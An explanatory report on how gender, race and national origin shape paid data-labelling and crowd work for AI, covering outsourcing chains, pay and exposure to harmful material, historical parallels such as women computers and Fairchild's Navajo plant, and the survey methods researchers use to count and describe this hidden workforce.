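# Race, gender and nationality in online crowd work and data labelling: what the studies show

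## What is data work, and when is it racialised or gendered?

Data work is paid work that produces, labels, checks or rates data for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Machine-learning models find patterns in examples, many of which are prepared by people. These workers draw outlines around pedestrians in street photographs, transcribe recordings, or judge which of two chatbot answers is better. Some work at home through websites that pay by the task, and others work in the offices of outsourcing firms in countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines. Large technology companies buy most of this labour from other firms and disclose little about it.

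Researchers, journalists and unions often describe the workforce as gendered, racialised or both. Work is gendered when being a woman or a man affects who does it, on what terms, or how others value it. It is racialised when employers, clients or platforms sort or value people by race, or by an origin they treat as race. Each word covers several claims, and the evidence can be much stronger for some than for others.

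### What data workers do

*A typology of artificial intelligence data work* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2024) describes the work as a pipeline. For a self-driving car, people first collect and organise street images. Annotators then mark every vehicle and cyclist, or track moving objects through three-dimensional laser scans. This tracking is among the hardest jobs that labelling firms train people to do. Later, workers check the trained model's output. A careless choice at an early stage can distort every later stage.

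*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of data workers in the United States by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes other kinds of work that chatbots and search engines require. Workers write example answers for a system to imitate. They also rate the system's own answers so that developers can adjust it towards the ones people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Others try to provoke a system into false or offensive output before the public does. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google results for the vendor Telus, compares the results of two versions of the algorithm for the same search and ranks them by how well they meet the user's needs. Some workers stand in for the AI altogether, as when staff in India remotely ran shops that customers thought were automatic.

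Content moderation, the screening of posts on social media, is a borderline case of data work. Muldoon and colleagues leave out moderators whose decisions never reach an AI system. Many decisions do reach one, which makes that moderation data work. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* that each verdict on a post becomes a labelled example, which platforms use to train their automatic filters.

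### One task, from the AI company to the worker

A case that became public in 2026 shows how a task can reach data workers. Meta sells Ray-Ban glasses with a camera and an AI assistant. According to The Decoder, the assistant processes speech, text, images and sometimes video, and Meta's terms allow the company to share the data with third parties. Some footage went to Sama, an outsourcing company under contract to Meta, whose workers in Nairobi labelled and described the objects in it. Meta used the results to train its models. The public learned of this because workers talked to two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten. According to Fortune (2026), they described footage of people changing clothes, using bathrooms and engaging in intimate activity.

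In 2023, Muldoon and colleagues studied the middle of such a chain by visiting Sama's centres in Kenya and Uganda and interviewing 46 workers and managers. In firms of this kind, managers pass down detailed instructions from the client. Quality checkers review the labels, and when an image does not fit the instructions, they send the question back up so the client can amend the rule. The client can also return a whole batch for correction. Some clients hire several outsourcing firms at once, rank them against each other and reward the best performers.

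The chain can be longer, even within the United States. Google buys rating work from GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese group Hitachi. GlobalLogic employs some raters itself and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. Raters on the same Google product can therefore have different employers and benefits, and some have no paid leave. A rater who wants better terms has to ask a firm that may control neither the budget nor the instructions.

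### Platforms, labelling companies and the expert tier

Data work takes place in three main settings. One is the microtask platform, a website that splits work into small tasks and pays a dispersed workforce for each one. Researchers have studied Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) most. When Jeff Bezos presented it in 2006, he gave the example of paying someone a penny to say whether a photograph contained a human. The client, or requester, posts a task, anyone eligible can take it, and the worker counts as an independent contractor. Software does most of the managing. Tubaro, Coville and colleagues (2022) observe in *Hidden inequalities* that these platforms look gender-neutral at first glance because requesters see little or nothing of a worker's profile. Some newer platforms handle only AI data and make workers pass training courses before they can reach the more skilled tasks. Microsoft runs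 its own platform, which is closed to outside clients.

Labelling companies hire people to work under human managers, usually in an office. They cost clients more than platforms do but offer supervision, confidentiality and staff who know the task. Muldoon and colleagues found that many of Sama's workers had been there for at least three to five years. Pidoux and colleagues, who mapped 17 large firms operating in 43 of Africa's 55 countries, found less stability. The 81 workers who answered their questionnaire typically reported short-term contracts. Both findings can be accurate, since a worker can spend years at one firm on a series of short contracts. The balance between platforms and companies also differs by place. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) describes a workforce that mostly finds the work through global platforms.

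The expert tier is better-paid data work for people with professional or academic credentials, and it has grown quickly. A computer can test whether code runs, but no comparable test exists for a legal memo or an advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to write out what a good one contains. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for attorneys, as PYMNTS reported in *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, one of the largest firms in this market, says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week.

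Data work with high hourly pay can still be insecure. Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a report for The Verge and New York Magazine, describes a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who had lost her livelihood to AI and took a job through Mercor. She had to accept monitoring software on her computer, and nobody told her which company's model she was training. The project paused two days after she started, and within days a supervisor announced that it was over. Her next offer came with 45 minutes' notice of an induction call on a Sunday evening.

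### Composition, distribution and cause

People often use "gendered" and "racialised" to make three claims at once. The first is about composition, or who does the work. The second is about distribution, or who gets the worse pay, the less secure contract or the more harmful material. The third is about cause, or whether the difference results from gender, race or origin itself rather than from another factor that accompanies it.

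Women can earn less than men on a platform even when they don't do most of the work. On a hypothetical platform, fifty men and fifty women all work the same hours. Anyone with at least a thousand approved tasks can take work worth $6 an hour, and everybody else gets work worth $3. If forty of the men and twenty of the women have reached a thousand, the men average $5.40 an hour and the women $4.20, which is 22 per cent less.

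The cause of the pay gap is harder to establish. A man and a woman with the same record earn the same, so comparing only people with equal experience would show no gender gap. The cause depends on why fewer women have reached a thousand tasks. If the platform opened last year in a region where most recruits happened to be women, the gap reflects when people joined and should shrink as they catch up. If women have been slower because they look after children and stop more often, gender does produce the gap by slowing how quickly they gain experience, and comparing people with equal experience hides that effect.

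In the reverse case, a labelling office might have eighty women among its hundred staff and pay everyone the same wage. Those staff would still earn much less than the client's mostly male engineers. A claim about distribution therefore means little unless its author states which groups are being compared.

Nakamura (2026), in *The Inattention Economy*, a history of the labour behind digital technology, writes that women of colour make up most of the workers in AI's supply chains. In surveys of microtask platforms, however, most of the workers reached in poorer countries are men. Nakamura's argument about how employers value women's work does not depend on how many of the workers are women, and it needs different evidence.

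The makeup of the workforce also affects the data. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that annotators' identity, social position and cultural background affect the labels they give, especially where a task calls for social judgement. Developers often treat disagreement between labellers as error and settle on one answer, but it can reveal a meaning that the categories missed. In one project the paper describes, a research team annotated gang-related Twitter posts together with people from the communities concerned, who caught meanings in the words, pictures and emoji that the researchers might have overlooked. Identity presumably matters less for tasks such as outlining a lorry. Where it does matter, a workforce drawn from a narrow group can skew a dataset even if every member earns a fair wage.

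### National origin and race

National origin is where a person was born or holds citizenship. Race is a social classification by supposed descent and appearance, and societies draw its lines differently. A platform that offers fewer tasks to people in Venezuela than to people in Canada is distinguishing between workers by country, whatever their race. Black and white Americans share a nationality, so a comparison between countries cannot show whether clients treat them differently. Most large studies of data work record a worker's country, but few record race.

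Scholars nevertheless call some differences of origin racialised, in either a narrow or a broad sense. In the narrow sense, which comes from Nakamura, race is "a process, not a product", in which people come to see a population as having traits that belong to the group and not to individuals. By that test, a low wage in Kenya is not racial in itself but becomes so when a manager or client explains the wage, or the choice of Kenyans for the job, by what Kenyans are supposedly like. Letters, brochures and interviews can show whether anyone gave such an explanation.

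On the broad understanding, work can be racialised whatever anybody says about the workers. Nakamura also draws on the idea of racial capitalism, a term she takes from Cedric Robinson, who argued in 1983 that industrial capitalism depended on the unfree labour of enslaved and colonised people. If today's outsourcing follows the same lines, it counts as racial. Pidoux and colleagues write of "digital apartheid" in this sense, and note that firms often choose sites by labour cost and old colonial ties, as French companies do in Madagascar. But a plain search for cheap labour would lead firms to much the same places. To separate the two explanations, researchers need cases where they predict different things, such as equally poor countries with different colonial histories, or workers of different races within one country.

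### Signs of exploitation

Exploitation means, roughly, that a company profits from a worker's weak position by offering terms that someone with better options would refuse. It has no single measure, so researchers look at observable conditions, starting with pay relative to local living costs. Kenyan workers at Sama earned less than $2 an hour for classifying disturbing material for ChatGPT, according to a Time investigation that Pidoux and colleagues cite. American workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey reported a median of $15 an hour, and a quarter of them still relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, the state health insurance for people on low incomes. The survey reached its 160 respondents through social media and worker networks, so these figures may not hold for American data workers in general.

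Unpaid time can turn an apparently decent rate into a low one. A task that pays 20 cents and takes four minutes has an effective hourly wage of $3, but if the worker first spent two minutes looking for the task, the real return is $2 an hour. In the American survey, two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent of respondents received pay for such time. On microtask platforms, requesters can also reject a finished task they judge to be poor and decline to pay for it. Muldoon and colleagues report growing concern among researchers and regulators that this happens often.

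Harmful exposure covers the violent, sexual and hateful material that workers view, and whether their employer provides any care. Nakamura reports that a Sama worker who labelled graphic descriptions of sexual abuse for OpenAI could not get the images out of their mind for weeks at a time.

Workers lack recourse when they have nobody to take a grievance to, or risk their jobs by raising it. For example, Meta ended its glasses contract with Sama less than two months after the Swedish reports, and 1,108 workers received six days' notice, as The Next Web reported in *Meta cancelled the contract*. Meta says Sama fell short of its standards, which Sama denies, and a Kenyan workers' organisation believes Meta wanted to silence the staff who had spoken out, according to Digital Trends. In either case, the workers had no say in the decision.

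A worker can meet several of these conditions and still want the job. Many of the Americans in the survey valued working from home at hours they chose, and a third reported a disability. The African Content Moderators Union, whose officers co-wrote the study by Pidoux and colleagues, objects to the working conditions and wants the work recognised as a skilled occupation.

### Women computers and "innate" skill

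Low-status work behind celebrated machines has a long history. The word "computer" first meant a person who calculates. *When Computers Were Women* (Light, 1999) shows that in the United States, ballistics computing was a man's job during the First World War and mostly a woman's by the Second. Nearly two hundred women calculated for the project that built ENIAC, America's first electronic computer, and six of them went on to program it. The work required advanced mathematical training, yet official classifications placed it among clerical or "subprofessional" jobs. In a 1942 memorandum, the federal aeronautics research agency acknowledged that the "girl computers" were faster and more accurate than its engineers would have been. It attributed this largely to the engineers' feeling that repetitive calculation wasted their education, although most of the women also had college degrees.

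In this case there is direct evidence that gender determined which jobs were open to women. In 1942 the War Department sorted every military occupation into suitable or unsuitable for women, and automatically ruled out any that involved supervising men. No data-work platform publishes a rule like that, so researchers have to infer the part gender plays from records of tasks and pay. Tubaro and colleagues connect the two periods by drawing on the historian Mar Hicks, who describes how employers undervalued women's computing jobs by treating them as uncreative "woman's work".

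Nakamura's study of Fairchild Semiconductor shows how work can be racialised as well as gendered. From 1965 to 1975 Fairchild, then the leading chip maker, ran an assembly plant on Navajo land at Shiprock, New Mexico. In 1974 it employed 922 Navajo people, most of them women, who used tweezers to build circuits under microscopes. Wages started at 75 cents an hour, below the federal minimum, and averaged $1.78. A 1969 brochure placed a photograph of a woven rug near an enlarged circuit with a similar pattern and credited the quality of the plant's work to "innate Navajo skill". Businessweek repeated the idea that years of weaving had prepared the women to memorise circuit designs.

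The argument let Fairchild treat painstaking labour as an inborn gift that did not merit extra pay. It also made a union seem unnecessary, because assembly now looked like a continuation of Navajo culture. Nakamura rejects this explanation. She argues that the women did the work well but took it because it was steady indoor employment in a place with almost no other jobs. Fairchild began to praise their talents only after it had learned of the tax relief, the free equipment and the absence of unions. *Indigenous Circuits*, an earlier and shorter account by Nakamura (2014), had itself traced the women's high reputation to their "nimble fingers", which suggests how easily the explanation is mistaken for plain description.

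Her main evidence is promotional material, press coverage and company documents. It shows how Fairchild justified the arrangement more clearly than how managers set wages, and Fairchild's plants in Singapore and Korea were even cheaper. Navajo leaders had also courted the company, lent it about $700,000 and hoped for an industrial economy. In 1975 activists of the American Indian Movement occupied the plant for eight days to protest against its conditions, and Fairchild closed it permanently. The assembly work moved to Asia, where managers soon attributed the same natural dexterity to another group of women.

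## How do researchers study a workforce that companies keep out of sight?

Historians can put the number of Navajo workers at Fairchild in 1974 at 922 because they all worked at one plant for one employer. Nobody has a comparable figure for data workers. Governments do not count them separately, and researchers have to find them through particular platforms, offices or unions. How researchers find them matters because people who answer a five-cent questionnaire on MTurk may differ from those who join a union's chat group, and both may differ from workers who do neither.

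### Why there is no census of data workers

Subcontracting hides many data workers under other job titles. Officers of the African Content Moderators Union told Pidoux and colleagues that outsourcing firms sometimes describe their whole business as "call centre services". Their staff may label data and moderate posts under contracts as customer service representatives, so a labour survey that sorted people by job title would count them as telephone staff. Official figures can miss platform workers too. Egypt's labour law of 2025 does not mention digital platforms, and in *Data Work in Egypt*, Raymond, Neveux and their co-authors urge the state to start measuring this work in its census.

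Many workers also feel unable to talk. Of the 63 people who answered a question about problems at work in the African questionnaire, 42 named strict confidentiality agreements and 52 named fear of reprisal for speaking up. Someone who has signed such an agreement may risk dismissal or a lawsuit by telling a researcher which company's data they label.

Workers on microtask platforms are hard to study because they are anonymous. An MTurk client sees each worker as a string of letters and numbers. Ordinary opinion polls draw names at random from a list, so everyone on the list has a known chance of selection. The Pew Research Center points out that nobody can do this with MTurk workers, because their contact details are confidential.

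Even Amazon's own list would count accounts, not people. Relatives sometimes share a login, and some workers rent or buy an account registered in another country to get tasks closed to their own. A couple who share an account look like one worker of one gender, and a person with two accounts looks like two workers. The only worldwide figures are expert guesses. *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (Posch, Bleier and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2015 estimate of about 9 million microtask workers, more than double the figure for 2013.

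### Surveys posted as paid tasks

Researchers who have no list of workers usually post a questionnaire on the platform as a paid task. This is cheap and quick and reaches people in many countries. In 2016 and 2017 Posch and colleagues surveyed workers in ten countries on CrowdFlower, a platform that later became part of Appen. They requested 900 responses per country in each of two rounds, eight months apart, and paid ten cents for each response. The make-up of the workforce hardly changed between rounds, so the results were probably not specific to one month.

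Frequent workers are easier to reach this way than occasional ones, because they are much more likely to see a survey before it fills up. The time of posting also affects who responds. Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018), in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, posted a new survey on MTurk every fifteen minutes for 28 months. At midnight Universal Time, which is evening in New York, about 90 per cent of respondents were in the United States. By 10 a.m. Universal Time, the share had fallen to about 45 per cent. Posch and colleagues allowed for this by collecting a third of their answers in working hours, a third in the evening and a third at weekends.

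Pay also affects who answers, because people won't take a survey that pays less than their reservation wage, the lowest pay they will accept for work. The CrowdFlower survey paid ten cents and had to stay open for at least 150 seconds, so the rate was no more than $2.40 an hour. Workers rated the pay as about the same as for other tasks or somewhat better, but anyone with steady access to tasks worth $10 an hour had little reason to take the survey. Adams-Prassl (2020), in *The Gender Wage Gap in an Online Labour Market*, tried to attract high earners by paying $2.50 for a ten-minute survey. Only 711 of the 1,805 workers she wanted to hear from replied, and they had completed more tasks than average.

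Researchers then discard some of the replies. Posch and colleagues asked their questions in English and included four attention checks. In the first round they rejected 55 per cent of responses from Indonesia and 20 per cent of those from the United States. Some of the rejected workers were clicking at random, but others probably struggled with English. The Indonesians who remained may therefore be better educated than Indonesian workers in general.

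Repeated surveys let researchers measure part of this bias. Workers could answer the MTurk survey again every thirty days, so Difallah and colleagues could see who came back most often. The odds of taking part were 1.46 times as high for Indian workers as for others. Indians made up 16 per cent of the raw responses, but 10 to 14 per cent after correction. Gender had no detectable link with how often people answered, which makes the survey's figures on women and men more trustworthy. Those figures could still be wrong if many women, or many men, never answered.

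### Counting workers by capture and recapture

Amazon has advertised access to more than 500,000 MTurk workers. Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015), in *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, estimated that a typical research team could reach far fewer. They used capture-recapture, a method that ecologists developed for counting wild animals. A biologist catches some birds, rings them, lets them go and later catches a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have rings, the ringed birds probably make up about a tenth of the whole population.

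Researchers can estimate the size of a platform's workforce with a method used to count birds, treating workers who answer a survey like birds that have been ringed. Suppose 500 workers answer in March and 400 answer in May, including 40 who also answered in March. Those 40 are a tenth of the May group. If the March group is likewise a tenth of everyone on the platform, it has about 5,000 workers. The formula is N = n1 × n2 / m, where n1 and n2 are the numbers who answered in each month, m is the number who answered in both, and N is the size of the workforce. Difallah and colleagues applied it to April and June 2015, when 2,812 and 2,828 workers answered and 593 did so both times, and estimated that there were about 13,400 workers.

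The formula assumes that nobody leaves between the two months and that everyone is equally likely to answer. Departures make the estimate too high, because people who have left cannot answer in the second month, which shrinks the overlap. Difallah and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that workers leave at a steady rate. They calculated that half of any group had left after 404 days, and their corrected estimate averaged about 12,000 workers.

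Very active workers push the estimate down, and by much more. Suppose the invented platform now has 250 regulars and 16,000 occasional workers. In March, 100 regulars and 400 occasional workers answer. In May, 80 regulars and 320 occasional workers do. Regulars had a 40 per cent chance of answering in March, so about 32 of the 80 who answer in May are repeat respondents. Occasional workers had a 2.5 per cent chance, so about 8 of the 320 are repeats. The totals are again 500, 400 and 40, and the formula again gives 5,000, although the platform has 16,250 workers. Regulars answer both times so often that they make up most of the overlap, which makes the whole population look small.

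Difallah and colleagues express this as a general rule. If *a* is a worker's propensity to answer, the overlap is 1 + Var(*a*)/E(*a*)² times what the simple formula predicts, and the estimate is too low by the same factor. Here E(*a*) is the average propensity and Var(*a*) is its variance, a measure of how much workers differ. The factor is 1 when all workers are equally likely to answer, and 3.25 (16,250 divided by 5,000) in the invented example.

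MTurk workers differed widely in how often they answered Difallah and colleagues' survey. If there had been 12,000 workers, all equally likely to answer, a typical worker would have answered about seven times in 28 months. Instead, an unexpectedly large number answered just once, and some answered far more often than chance would explain. Difallah and colleagues fitted a curve to this pattern and estimated that 78 per cent of workers had never answered, which means that the 39,461 people they had reached belonged to a workforce of about 178,800. Two other methods gave a minimum of 97,579 and a range of 125,000 to 130,000. Only about 2,450 workers were available at any one moment.

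Some of the difference arises because the larger estimates cover everyone who was available over more than two years, whereas Stewart and colleagues estimated how many people one laboratory could reach. But Difallah and colleagues also argue that the earlier figure was too low because Stewart's team removed the most active workers and treated the rest as equally likely to take part. Records from CloudResearch, a firm that recruits MTurk workers for research, support the larger numbers. *How Many Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers Are There in 2019?* reports that more than half of the American workers the firm dealt with in each of the previous three years were new to the platform. The estimate of 178,800 still depends on the shape of the fitted curve, and shared accounts distort it to an unknown degree.

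### Browser logs and first names

Browser plug-ins can record what workers do, so researchers need not rely on workers' memories. MTurk workers installed a plug-in called CrowdWorkers to find out how much tasks paid per hour, and it logged when they accepted and submitted each task. Adams-Prassl obtained its records for 2015 to 2017, covering 2,683 workers and almost 2.5 million tasks, and could calculate each worker's effective hourly wage. Data copied from MTurk's public pages cannot be used for this, because they show which tasks are on offer but not who completes them or how quickly.

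The log covers only people who chose to install the plug-in. The plug-in appealed mainly to less experienced workers, since those with technical skills could use scripts that did the same job. The log also leaves out the unpaid time workers spent searching for tasks.

The plug-in did not collect gender, so Adams-Prassl inferred it from the first name each worker had used to sign up. She classed a name as female or male only if it was at least ten times as common for one gender as for the other in the 1990 United States census. A name shared by 900 women and 200 men would be left unclassified, as would any name missing from the census files. She could not assign a gender to 878 workers, about a third of the total.

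The 878 excluded workers did tasks that paid 8.6 cents on average, compared with 10.5 cents for the others, and their typical hourly pay was roughly a fifth lower. The rule probably also excludes people of some origins more than others, since many Indian, African and East Asian names were rare in the United States in 1990. Adams-Prassl repeated her analysis on all the workers, leaving out gender, and found much the same patterns as among those she could classify. This supports her findings on how tasks and schedules relate to pay, but it cannot show whether the gap she found between women's and men's hourly earnings also held among the excluded workers, because nobody knows which of them were women.

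### Interviews and fieldwork

Ethnographers spend time in a workplace or community, watching and talking to people. In a labelling office they usually need the employer's permission, and the manager who grants it can influence which teams they see and which staff feel free to talk. Interviewing former employees avoids this problem but may bring in more people with a grievance. Of the 81 people who completed the African questionnaire, 67 were out of work at the time.

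Fieldwork can reveal distinctions that a survey's categories miss. The sociologist Milagros Miceli recalls in *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry* that she met Syrian refugees in Bulgaria who were labelling satellite images for drones. A survey that asked only where people lived would have counted them as workers in Bulgaria without recording that they were refugees, which may explain why they took the job.

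Conversations with workers can also show that recorded answers are unreliable. For their Egyptian study, Raymond and her co-authors held ten online focus groups with 26 people and followed workers' chat groups on WhatsApp, Facebook and Telegram. Some participants thought they would get more work if they hid their qualifications, and one wondered whether to stop mentioning an engineering degree, so platform profiles may understate how educated the workers are. Another participant said that an intermediary held payments for 39 days. Once researchers know about such a delay, they can use a survey to find out how many workers it affects, which they cannot learn from 26 volunteers.

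Posch and colleagues combined the two approaches on a small scale. Before their main survey they asked 900 workers in the United States, Spain and India to describe in their own words how they spent their platform earnings. Two of the researchers sorted the replies into groups, such as living expenses, savings and education, and used these as the answer options in the main survey.

### Research led by data workers

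In a worker-led inquiry, data workers choose the questions and study their own workplaces. The idea goes back to 1880, when Karl Marx published a hundred questions for French workers to answer about their conditions. *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, by Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, describes how they adapted it for the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which 25 data workers took part between 2023 and 2025. The workers came from Kenya, Nigeria, Lebanon, Syria, Brazil, Colombia, Venezuela, France, Germany and Spain. The project's website gives smaller totals of 19 workers and nine countries.

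The organisers recruited workers they knew from years of research and campaigning. Each worker committed to 50 to 70 hours over two or three months, at €35 an hour, the wage of a junior academic researcher in Germany. They received training in research methods and data management, and each had an adviser from the organising team. They then interviewed or surveyed colleagues, using a budget to pay them, and chose how to present the results. The 21 finished works include reports, comics, podcasts and films. Local lawyers checked each one before publication.

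This approach can reach people who would not talk to an outsider. In Germany, three Meta content moderators working for the outsourcing company Telus Digital had signed strict confidentiality agreements. They adapted Marx's questionnaire, interviewed their colleagues and turned the result into a podcast. They used pseudonyms, distorted the voices and recorded in German, because their accents in English might have identified them. In Kenya, Botlhokwa Ranta, who had moderated content at Sama, interviewed migrant women there about gender-based violence and their dependence on work visas. Revisiting these accounts distressed her, and the organisers hired a trauma therapist.

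One objection is that the participants have a stake in the findings. The project admitted only people already involved in organising their fellow workers, which excluded anyone who likes the job and avoids the union. Its organisers also say they want the results to support such organising. Miceli and colleagues reply that no research method is neutral and that workers know their own conditions best. They also report that one participant defended free-market policies and criticised socialism, so the participants did not all agree.

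The objection matters more for some claims than for others. If a moderator describes a contract clause or a rule about breaks, a researcher can check the account against documents and other testimony, so the moderator's politics make little difference. But a researcher cannot use the testimony of 25 committed organisers to show that most workers at a firm feel exploited, because that requires a representative sample of its staff.

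### Mapping the industry in Africa

Pidoux and colleagues worked with a workers' organisation to study the companies themselves. From August 2024 to March 2025, university researchers who also belonged to the campaign group PersonalData.IO met officers of the African Content Moderators Union online every week. Everyone gathered information on firms they knew, and the group looked up headquarters, offices, staff numbers and clients on company websites. The moderators' experience was essential because outsourcing firms change their names and obscure what they do. A data scientist merged the entries into one map, which the whole group checked.

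Such a map shows where firms operate and whom they serve, but it cannot show how many people do data work in each place. Its makers relied mainly on the union's knowledge of East and West Africa, so it may miss firms elsewhere on the continent. Some firms also hire Africans to work from home and have no local office to map. The staff numbers need particular caution, since Pidoux and colleagues list more than three million employees for one company, Africashore, which would make it the largest private employer in the world. *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (2026), an article from Brown University, describes a similar project by the student Cunyan Ma, who linked 13 labelling companies to 141 clients and to worker sites in 31 countries. Ma uses the locations of the firms' delivery centres as a proxy for where the workers are, and does not consider the map comprehensive.

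The union also helped to write the questionnaire and sent it out through its own network. Its officers adjusted the wage brackets to local salaries, which outsiders might have got wrong. Most of the people reached this way were former Sama staff, and 62 of the 66 who gave a location were in Kenya. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports a similar survey of Kenyan workers, in which ten questions sent to a messaging channel run by a data workers' collective drew 134 unpaid responses, 57 of them from women. In both surveys the most common pay band was below the Kenyan average. Since both samples came through workers' organisations in the same country, their agreement is weaker evidence than a match with payroll records would be.

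### Why few surveys record race

Difallah and colleagues asked MTurk workers for their gender, year of birth, marital status, household size, income and location, but not their race. Posch and colleagues asked seven demographic questions, none about race. Ipeirotis had earlier asked 1,000 MTurk workers about race, in a 2010 survey for *Demographics of Mechanical Turk*, but published no results for that question. Some studies do report race, including a 2017 comparison of three platforms by Peer and colleagues, which found the greatest racial diversity on CrowdFlower.

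One difficulty is that racial categories differ between countries. The United States census distinguishes white, Black and Asian people, among others. Brazil's has a separate category for brown, or *pardo*, and Kenya's asks about ethnic community, such as Kikuyu or Luo. On an American form, nearly every worker in Nairobi would tick the same box, so the data would not show any difference in treatment between Kenyan communities. The 1,000 workers in Ipeirotis's survey came from 66 countries, and a questionnaire that used local categories for each would produce results that researchers could not combine.

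Many researchers who study data work are based in Europe, where the law can also discourage them from asking about race. European Union rules specially protect information about racial or ethnic origin, and researchers may collect it only on certain grounds, such as the person's explicit consent. In France, which is stricter, the Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity may use objective facts such as geographical origin but may not be based on race or ethnic origin.

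In small projects, reporting workers' race could also identify them. For *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments about gender, three people from each of India, Kenya and Nigeria labelled comments from their own country. The documentation gives the gender, age range and education of each team but leaves out more sensitive characteristics, because readers might work out who is in a team of three.

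These obstacles are smallest in the United States, where official categories exist and researchers may freely ask about race. Three-quarters of respondents to the five-cent MTurk survey lived there. If Difallah and colleagues had added a seventh question, about race, they would have learned the race of tens of thousands of American data workers.

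## Who does the work, by gender and country?

Nearly every survey of platform workers records gender and country, even when it leaves out race. The share of women varies so much by country, platform and year that there is no general answer to whether most data workers are women. Women made up 63 per cent of the Americans in a November 2009 survey on MTurk and 24 per cent of the Egyptians in a 2024 survey on two other platforms. Surveys of this kind reach people who work through platforms but not the staff of labelling companies, whom employers recruit in other ways.

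### American women and Indian men on MTurk

Amazon's payment rules shaped the early workforce. At first the company paid cash only to workers with an American bank account and gave everyone else gift cards. Between 70 and 80 per cent of workers lived in the United States, and about 70 per cent of all workers were women. Researchers pictured the workforce as stay-at-home mothers adding to the household budget, office workers on a coffee break and students earning a few dollars. Amazon later began paying Indian workers in rupees.

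In Ipeirotis's February 2010 survey, 46.8 per cent of workers lived in the United States and 34 per cent in India. The paper's abstract gives the shares as about 50 and 40 per cent, which overstates the Indian share. Women clearly outnumbered men among the Americans, and men outnumbered women among the Indians.

*Who are the Crowdworkers?* (Ross, Irani and colleagues, 2010) tracked the same shift across six surveys between March 2008 and November 2009, the first two by Ipeirotis. Indians were 5 per cent of respondents in November 2008 and 36 per cent a year later. In the last survey, women were 63 per cent of the Americans and 34 per cent of the Indians. The Indian workers were younger, and about 27 per cent of them said they sometimes or always relied on MTurk "to make basic ends meet", compared with about 14 per cent of the Americans.

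Difallah and colleagues ran the largest survey, from March 2015 to July 2017. They found that women were 55 per cent of the American respondents, while men were the majority in most other countries. Women were 51 per cent of all respondents, and three-quarters of respondents were American, so women must have been about 39 per cent of the rest.

During that survey, in May 2016, the American share also dropped sharply as more Canadians, Britons and others appeared. Difallah and colleagues believe Amazon had lifted a restriction, in place since 2012, on new accounts from abroad. The foreign share then slowly fell back.

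Women's majority among American workers has shrunk over the years, and one large survey did not find it. In 2015 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, surveyed 686 Americans on MTurk, of whom 48 per cent were women. *Digital labour platforms and the future of work* (Berg, Furrer and colleagues, 2018) reports that men's lead had grown by the ILO's second survey in 2017. In a sample of 686, chance alone would rarely produce 48 per cent if the true share were the 55 per cent that Difallah and colleagues found. Their survey and the ILO's probably attracted different people. Difallah and colleagues' questions took about thirty seconds to answer, whereas the ILO's covered work history, earnings and job conditions. Berg and colleagues suspect that their respondents were unusually keen to give an opinion about the work.

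### Why a pooled share of women says little

Ross and colleagues report that the share of women among all MTurk respondents fell from 60 to 52 per cent during their study. Most of that fall could have come from a change in each country's share of respondents, without any change in the gender balance within either country.

The share of women on a platform is the average of the countries' shares of women, weighted by each country's share of workers. If a platform has only American and Indian workers, W = s × w₁ + (1 − s) × w₂, where W is the share of women on the platform, s is the Indian share of workers, and w₁ and w₂ are the shares of women among Indian and American workers, respectively.

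If women remain 34 per cent of Indian workers (w₁) and 63 per cent of American workers (w₂), as in the survey of November 2009, they make up 62 per cent of the platform when 5 per cent of workers are Indian, 53 per cent when 36 per cent are Indian, and 43 per cent when 70 per cent are Indian. The platform goes from mostly women to mostly men although the share of women within each country does not change. In the actual surveys, the share of women among American workers also fell, from 72 per cent in November 2008 to 63 per cent in November 2009. Part of that drop may come from a change of method, since Ipeirotis paid one cent for the earlier survey and Ross and colleagues paid ten for the later one.

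The ILO surveyed about 3,500 workers in 75 countries over two rounds. The 2017 round had 2,350 usable responses from five platforms (MTurk, CrowdFlower, Clickworker, Microworkers and Prolific). Berg and colleagues report that one worker in three was a woman, and one in five in developing countries.

Those proportions depend partly on how the ILO built its sample. It collected between 355 and 556 responses from each platform, although the platforms differ in size. On MTurk it also sought out Indian workers, who made up 52 per cent of the sample but only about 18 per cent of the platform. If the share of women among each country's workers were the same as in 2009, women would be about 48 per cent of such a sample and about 57 per cent of MTurk itself. Oversampling Indians was a sensible way to learn about them, but it means that "one in three" describes the ILO's respondents, and nobody knows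 the corresponding figure for the world's platform workers.

*Data Work in Egypt* cites a World Bank estimate by Datta and colleagues (2023) that millions of people earn income from "online gig work". That category includes freelance designers and programmers as well as people who label images, so its gender balance may differ from that of data work.

### Ten countries on one platform

The most useful evidence on country differences comes from CrowdFlower. It attracted a more international workforce than MTurk, probably because independent partner sites paid its workers and offered more payment methods. Posch and colleagues kept 11,946 responses from their two rounds in ten countries, enough to report each country separately.

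Women were the majority in only two of the ten countries, the United States and the Philippines. In the Philippines they were 52 per cent of respondents in 2016 and 55 per cent in 2017. Men were the majority in Germany, Spain, Brazil, Russia, Mexico, India, Indonesia and Venezuela, and in most of these they were more than 60 per cent of respondents. The share of women rose slightly between 2016 and 2017 in every country except Russia, with the largest rise in Spain, from 30 to 35 per cent.

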